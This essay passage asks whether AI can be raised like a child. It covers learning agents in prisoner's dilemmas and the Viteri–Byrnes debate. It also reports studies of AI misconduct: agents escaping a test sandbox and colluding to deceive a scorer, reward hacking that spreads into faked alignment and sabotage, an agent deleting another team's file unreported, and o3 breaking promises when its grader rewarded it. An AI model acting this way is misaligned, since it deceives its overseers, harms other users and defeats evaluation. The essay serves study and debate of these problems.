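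These agents learned what a way of speaking does by using it and seeing what happened, like the small girl in Wallis's example who said "duck" and was taken to the pond. But they learned very little language this way, because a separate program, already trained on text, recognised the style of each request, and the researchers wrote the replies in advance. The agents' only goal was to live longer, so they learned to treat partners as a source of protection. Social consequences taught them which words work on whom, but people also need that knowledge to swindle others.

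### When company leads to cooperation

Learning among other agents can lead to cooperation or exploitation, and one experiment produced both. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) at Google trained small neural networks to maximise only their own reward in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each network played half of its games against another learner and half against an opponent with a fixed strategy drawn at random. The network's input did not label which kind of opponent it faced.

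| How the agents trained | How two learners ended up playing |
|---|---|
| With varied partners, identity hidden | Both cooperated |
| With varied partners, identity revealed | Both defected |
| With one other learner only | Both defected |

The researchers traced the cooperation, unexpectedly, to extortion. An agent that meets many kinds of partner, without being told which is which, has to work out each one's strategy during the game and adapt to it, which makes it exploitable. Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. Ann cooperates eight times in nine after both have cooperated, half the time after only Ben has defected, one time in three after only she has defected, and never after both have defected. If Ben always defects, both soon earn 1 a round. If he always cooperates, Ann cooperates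 three quarters of the time, so he averages 2.25 and she averages 3.5. If Ben adapts to Ann's strategy, he will therefore cooperate, and Ann will earn more than she would from mutual cooperation.

Weis and her co-authors trained an agent to adapt to its opponents during a game, stopped its training, and then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned on its own to extort the first. But when two extortioners played each other and both kept learning, each made it profitable for the other to cooperate more, and they moved toward full cooperation. Agents that knew from the start whom they faced had no need to adapt during the game, so they couldn't be extorted, and they settled on defection.

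The agents therefore learned to cooperate because they trained with a variety of partners, though those that trained with a single partner also missed some initial practice on games between random strategies. They gained the skill of cooperating without a motive to cooperate, since the same kind of agent cooperated with a partner that could push back and took advantage of one that couldn't. Weis and her co-authors think that language models could learn to cooperate in this way because they already adapt to their input. So far the evidence comes from small networks playing one game.

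**Repeated meetings** matter because extortion and reciprocity both work only when agents will meet again. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners come to cooperate, and finds that they can when they value the future over a short-term temptation. This agrees with the earlier calculation for a selfish Ann. The Reciprocator also needed at least three meetings, even though it cares about some of its partners.

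When agents can leave bad partners, they have another reason to behave well. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) studies rules such as "out-for-tat", under which two players stay together only if both cooperated. According to *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), choosing partners lets cooperators find each other, but their popularity also attracts many defectors. Cooperators then have to learn to retaliate against each one, whereas a defector has to learn only how to exploit the partner it has picked.

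Designers can also bring about cooperation more directly, by changing the agents' **rewards**. If they give Ann and Ben the sum of their payoffs, Ann gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting when Ben cooperates, and 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting when he defects. Cooperating is now always better, because the designers have in effect set *w* to one. They can't do this when the agents belong to rival companies. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) therefore studies how an agent that sees only its own reward can keep cooperation going, resist exploitation and win over a partner that would otherwise defect. It also mentions a 2019 method in which simulated evolution shapes the agents' inner rewards to encourage altruism, and each agent then learns from those rewards among the others. Like a human child, such an agent would have an inherited disposition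 before it began to learn.

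## Proposals to raise an AI as a child is raised

Some people want to go beyond shaping an agent's inner rewards and give an AI a childhood. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri (2023) imagines an AI with a loving mother, playmates it has to get on with and a society in which it has to find a place. He thinks nurture matters more than nature once an AI is capable enough, though he expects most AI safety researchers to think that an AI raised this way would still turn out alien. Nurture here means the training data and procedure, while nature means transistors, the transformer design and gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections by which networks learn.

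### Octopuses with chip factories

Viteri starts by observing that minds that work well don't vary much. The most capable AI systems all have nearly the same design, and image classifiers that are accurate enough tend to develop the same internal features, such as detectors for curves. Viteri argues that whatever pushes capable minds toward the same concepts should also push them toward similar values, because values are made of concepts. Nobody can want paperclips, for example, without a concept of a paperclip. This argument is meant to answer a critic who might accept that capable minds share concepts but deny that they share values.

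He then imagines a history in which octopuses invent the transformer. They would first need computers, chip factories, global supply chains and a way to settle prices, all of which require large-scale cooperation. Cooperation gets harder as groups grow, especially when one defection can ruin things for everyone. If each of ten partners independently keeps an agreement 99% of the time, all ten keep it 90% of the time. With 100 partners that falls to 37%, and with 1,000 it almost never happens. Viteri expects octopuses who had overcome this problem to have "reasonably human values". He adds that people have learned to cooperate in ever larger groups, which sounds to him a lot like moral progress, where people come to care about more and more others.

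The octopuses stand for AI. Even if competition would eventually produce good values without researchers' help, Viteri thinks a fast AI could become able to destroy people long before competition had made it wise, so researchers have to act as "good parents" in the meantime. He also appeals to the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods that use more computing power keep outperforming systems with human knowledge written into them. If that is true of values as well as chess, researchers should arrange for an AI to learn good values rather than try to write them in.

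The inference from shared concepts to shared values is weak. A phone scammer and the detective looking for him need the same concepts of trust, fear and savings, but they want opposite things. Viteri acknowledges in an appendix that the inference from cooperation to good values also has a gap, since a civilisation devoted to making paperclips could coordinate very well.

Something like this has since happened on a small scale. Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July escaped the closed system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board, looking for ways to cheat by deceiving the test's automatic scorer.

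The argument about competition explains why somebody would have to step in early, but it gives no reason to think that a childhood would work. The case for raising an AI therefore depends on Viteri's other claim, that training shapes values more than design does.

### A rock in a loving family

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputed that claim in the discussion under the essay's forum version. He wrote that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. Viteri replied that he was talking about an AI, so Byrnes described an AI that wanders around the family's house until it finds a chess set, then spends ten years playing against itself with the methods of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. This AI has the same home as a human child but learns only which chess positions are good. Byrnes argued that a home becomes training data only when someone specifies how events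 there change the learner.

Children are born with much of that specification. In most places they play together because they want to, without any adult forcing them, and Byrnes attributes this to a play drive in the brain that many other animals share. An AI that doesn't want to play with other children won't have a human childhood, however many playmates it has. Its programmers would have to give it that motive, and then its good character would owe a lot to its nature.

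Byrnes made a similar point about hunger. Suppose the family raises a system that learns only to predict what it sees and hears. The mother says "How are", and the system continues "you doing, my sweet child?", because that is what she usually says next. It will say "I'm hungry" when other people tend to say it, and never because it is hungry. If engineers add an internal hunger signal, the system will learn to ignore it, because the signal doesn't help it predict anyone's words.

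This is a sound objection to pretraining alone, but other kinds of training can make a system use such a signal. A robot rewarded for reaching its charger in time will learn to attend to its battery, though somebody has to choose that reward. If people help when it says "my battery is low", it may learn to say so because it is true. The apes raised in human homes resemble the chess program, since they had families and playmates but took from them mostly what helped them get things.

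Byrnes gives the example of an AI that exactly copies a sociopath's brain. He would expect it to grow up as a sociopath even if a loving family raised it in a normal neighbourhood and sent it to school. Viteri agreed. Byrnes also cited twin and adoption studies, which he takes to show that parents have little effect on their children's adult personality within the ordinary range of homes. Nearly everyone in such studies had normal human drives and adequate care, so the studies help explain why people differ, but not whether a person could do without those drives or that care. Byrnes excludes severe neglect from his claim, and the trial in Bucharest suggests that this exception is important.

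### The kindergarten phase

Viteri accepts that programmers have to build something in, but thinks they can limit their influence by shaping the loop in which an AI interacts with its surroundings instead of telling it what to do. In one design he describes, several language models train on related texts and can send each other messages. Each model keeps a written summary of its situation, reads incoming messages, replies, and adjusts itself to predict them better. What one model has read can help another predict its own text, so each has a reason to keep exchanging messages. Viteri expects the others to stop talking to a model that lies or wastes their time, which would favour honest and efficient communicators. He calls this the "kindergarten phase".

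Viteri's design gives a model peers, but his description doesn't explain why they would catch a lie or then stop dealing with the liar. If they did both, a model would learn that honesty benefits it, much as the small networks that Weis and her co-authors trained learned to cooperate with partners that could push back. It might still lie to anyone who couldn't check. Another commenter asked whether a system that benefits from predictable surroundings would simply break its own sensors. Viteri answered that his expectations were an empirical prediction and could be wrong.

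Viteri also narrowed his main claim, arguing that nurture matters more than nature only above some level of competence. Byrnes replied that cruel people can be extremely competent and gave Hitler and the physicist William Shockley as examples. Viteri expects competition to weed out such people to the extent that they damage communication around them. That may be true over a long enough period, but it doesn't protect the people who have to deal with them now.

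Viteri and Byrnes disagree partly about what counts as nurture. Viteri includes the whole training procedure, even the rewards, which Byrnes considers part of an AI's nature. Byrnes is right that being among others can't replace a built-in motive, and Viteri offers no example in which it does. But the motive can be simple. The Bayesian Reciprocator's fits in one line of algebra, although its designers also had to supply a model of other minds. So Viteri could still be right that a few simple choices by the programmers, followed by the right experience, would be enough. He could also be right that two systems with the same design can end up with very different characters, depending on how people train them.

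### A second-hand upbringing

Byrnes complained that no child reads the internet before birth, so a model that has read it isn't having a human childhood. The model might still have gained some of the benefits of one, because human writing describes many childhoods. Suppose a model reads a story in which a girl cheats at marbles, the others send her home, and she comes back the next day to apologise. To predict the story well, the model has to learn that children who cheat lose their playmates, and how people apologise.

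A girl who is sent home for cheating at a game learns what the other players expect of her, and because she wants to play, she also gets a reason to stop cheating. A model that only reads about this during pretraining can learn what people expect of each other, but it doesn't miss the game, so it can learn those expectations without gaining any stake in meeting them.

The same text also contains many bad examples, including swindlers, bullies, and decades of stories about machines that turn on their makers. The news site Claw Times reports that Anthropic sees a feedback loop in which public discussion of dangerous AI becomes training data and models imitate what people fear. If so, one thing models learn from people, as children do, is what people expect of them.

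### Is there anyone to raise?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, disagree with the assumption behind these proposals that a language model is the sort of thing that could have an upbringing. They extend Gopnik's comparison of language models with writing and libraries to markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which leaves out most of the detail but lets strangers coordinate. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of writing into a form that people can search, combine and rework. Someone who asks it for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

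On this view, people mistake the model for a person because stories have always used invented characters to pass on information, and the chatbot is another such character, like Hercules or Peter Rabbit. Real agents perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their ideas about it and form new goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do these things, but they think that large models don't, and that making them bigger won't help. *AI as Social Technology* (2026) restates the position and calls it a category error to think of such models as self-motivated agents in the making. If so, a large model can't be raised as a child is, any more than a library can.

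A thing can be both a social technology and an agent. Farrell and colleagues mention that companies can have a kind of legal personhood. A company processes information from thousands of people, but it can also break a contract, so its customers have good reason to ask how it treats them. The same is true of a language model once developers have trained it to pursue tasks over many steps. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, an article in The Decoder, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a mistake in the set-up made a model's task impossible. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into the institute's own systems.

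This answer requires only that training can change how the model acts, not that the model has feelings or a self. Farrell and colleagues are still right that the model's "character" comes from the work of a great many people, some of whom own the model and profit from it, and talk of child-rearing can hide this.

### How developers shape a character

Developers do most of this shaping after pretraining. Anthropic uses written principles as well as sample conversations and human ratings. In its Constitutional AI method, a model criticises its own answer using one of these principles and rewrites it, and the developers then train the model on the rewritten version. This resembles a parent saying "try asking for that again, nicely", though Viteri calls the method heavy-handed.

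OpenAI teaches its models an order of authority, in which the company's policies come before users' requests. Such training can be hard to undo. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) retrained an OpenAI model to please one particular party, but early versions often went back to OpenAI's order of authority.

One possible explanation for why this works is the "persona selection model", which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced in February 2026. It treats Claude as something like a character in a story that the AI is writing. In this model, pretraining teaches the network to continue a text as almost anyone would, which gives it many characters with second-hand upbringings. Post-training then makes one of them, the assistant, much more likely than the rest and develops it further.

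An experiment from Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group, fits this idea well. Hubinger and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained model some ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic uses. As expected, the model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious people and fake agreement with its developers' aims, and it tried to sabotage the study's code. Nobody had rewarded it for these other behaviours. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, most of this other misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, and Anthropic now uses this technique in training Claude.

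The result is strange if training only strengthens or weakens particular actions. It makes more sense if the model has learned from text what sort of character cheats. A child who keeps getting away with cheating may come to think of herself as a cheat, but bluffing in a card game that allows it doesn't make her a liar.

Repairing the damage was harder. After Hubinger and colleagues gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, much as a child may behave well at home but badly at school. More varied safety training helped.

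Anthropic has had similar trouble outside experiments. After a series of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, it wrote that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward bad conduct and is expanding the training meant to produce good conduct, but it calls the subject "unsettled science".

Training an AI most resembles raising a child in the way it teaches norms. Developers state norms, give examples and correct violations, and a model can apply what it learns to situations it wasn't trained on. The resemblance is weakest in relationships. A child wants the approval of particular people and has to keep living with them, while a model gets a score from a stranger or, increasingly, from a program. A model also has no playmates, and Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera argue that children learn to cooperate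 as equals mainly from playmates. A developer also has far more power over a model than any parent has over a child. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested post-training as a pressure to cooperate, but they had no way of measuring motive.

### Who cheats, and how often

Cheating on tasks can help show a model's motives, because a model can know what its user wants and do something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring programs to get impossibly high scores. When the evaluators asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they had the social understanding to know users wouldn't want them.

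In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often agents do this. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, which is a plain case of exploitation.

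| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

All these models learned from human writing, so that alone evidently doesn't determine how they behave. But they also differ in size, exact training text, the amount of reinforcement learning and the tasks used for it, and safety training, and the table can't show which of these matters most. The small differences near the top may be due to chance, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

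Two comparisons make post-training a likely cause. Google's models differ from one another as much as models from rival companies do. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, with no clear link to how capable a model was. It concluded that training techniques, including those meant to instil good behaviour, substantially affect how often a model cheats. This conclusion is a judgement, not the result of an experiment that varied only the training. Hubinger and colleagues' study comes closer to such an experiment.

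The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating, Gemini 75% and Grok 78%, as IT Brew reports in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Claude again did much better than the other two, but these figures don't measure a model's general honesty. Mantas Mazeika, who helped make the benchmark, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating down. A person who stops cheating when somebody mentions it may have misunderstood the rules, or may have realised that somebody was watching.

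### Honest for whose sake?

A low cheating rate is ambiguous in the same way. A model may avoid cheating because its user wouldn't want it, or because it expects the grader, the program that scores its work during training or testing, to penalize cheating. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart.

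Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one way of writing code and that users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses its grader's preferred style far more often than the second copy uses that same style, the model is following the grader. The researchers used training documents rather than simply stating the preferences in a prompt, because a model may recognise such a statement as a test. They made the users' preference conflict with the grader's because a well-meaning model might otherwise infer that users like whatever the grader likes.

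They applied this to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had received no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, the model's preference changed relatively little over the run.

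The researchers then gave the model a harder test, in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| Promises broken (%) | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one example, the late model recalled that leadership counted a broken commitment as a failure even if the task got done. After reasoning that the grader would run tests, it made the promise and broke it. A second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

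On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise was smaller and less certain. The rise might also have occurred just because later versions absorb invented documents better, though Højmark and colleagues checked this and other explanations and found none adequate. The run left out safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. But another result supports the same conclusion. When Redwood Research trained an open-weight OpenAI model to cheat on tests, its average tilt toward the grader in one coding habit rose from 33 points to 86. The same kind of training raised the tilt of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, only from 2 to 15, so the size of the effect varies between models.

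Training can therefore change whom a model tries to satisfy as well as what it does. This supports Viteri's belief in the power of training, but it is also a warning to anyone who hopes to raise an AI well by rewarding good behaviour. The model from late in training kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty, and an observer who saw only those cases might have called it trustworthy. Children also learn to behave when an adult is looking, but most have other reasons to be kind, such as wanting their friends to like them, and the o3 training run rewarded nothing of that sort.

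A laboratory that raised models in Viteri's kindergarten could use the same method to find out what they had learned. It could teach one copy of a model that the other models still shun liars, and teach another copy that they no longer notice lies. If only the first copy stayed honest, the kindergarten would have taught the model to be honest only when honesty benefits it.
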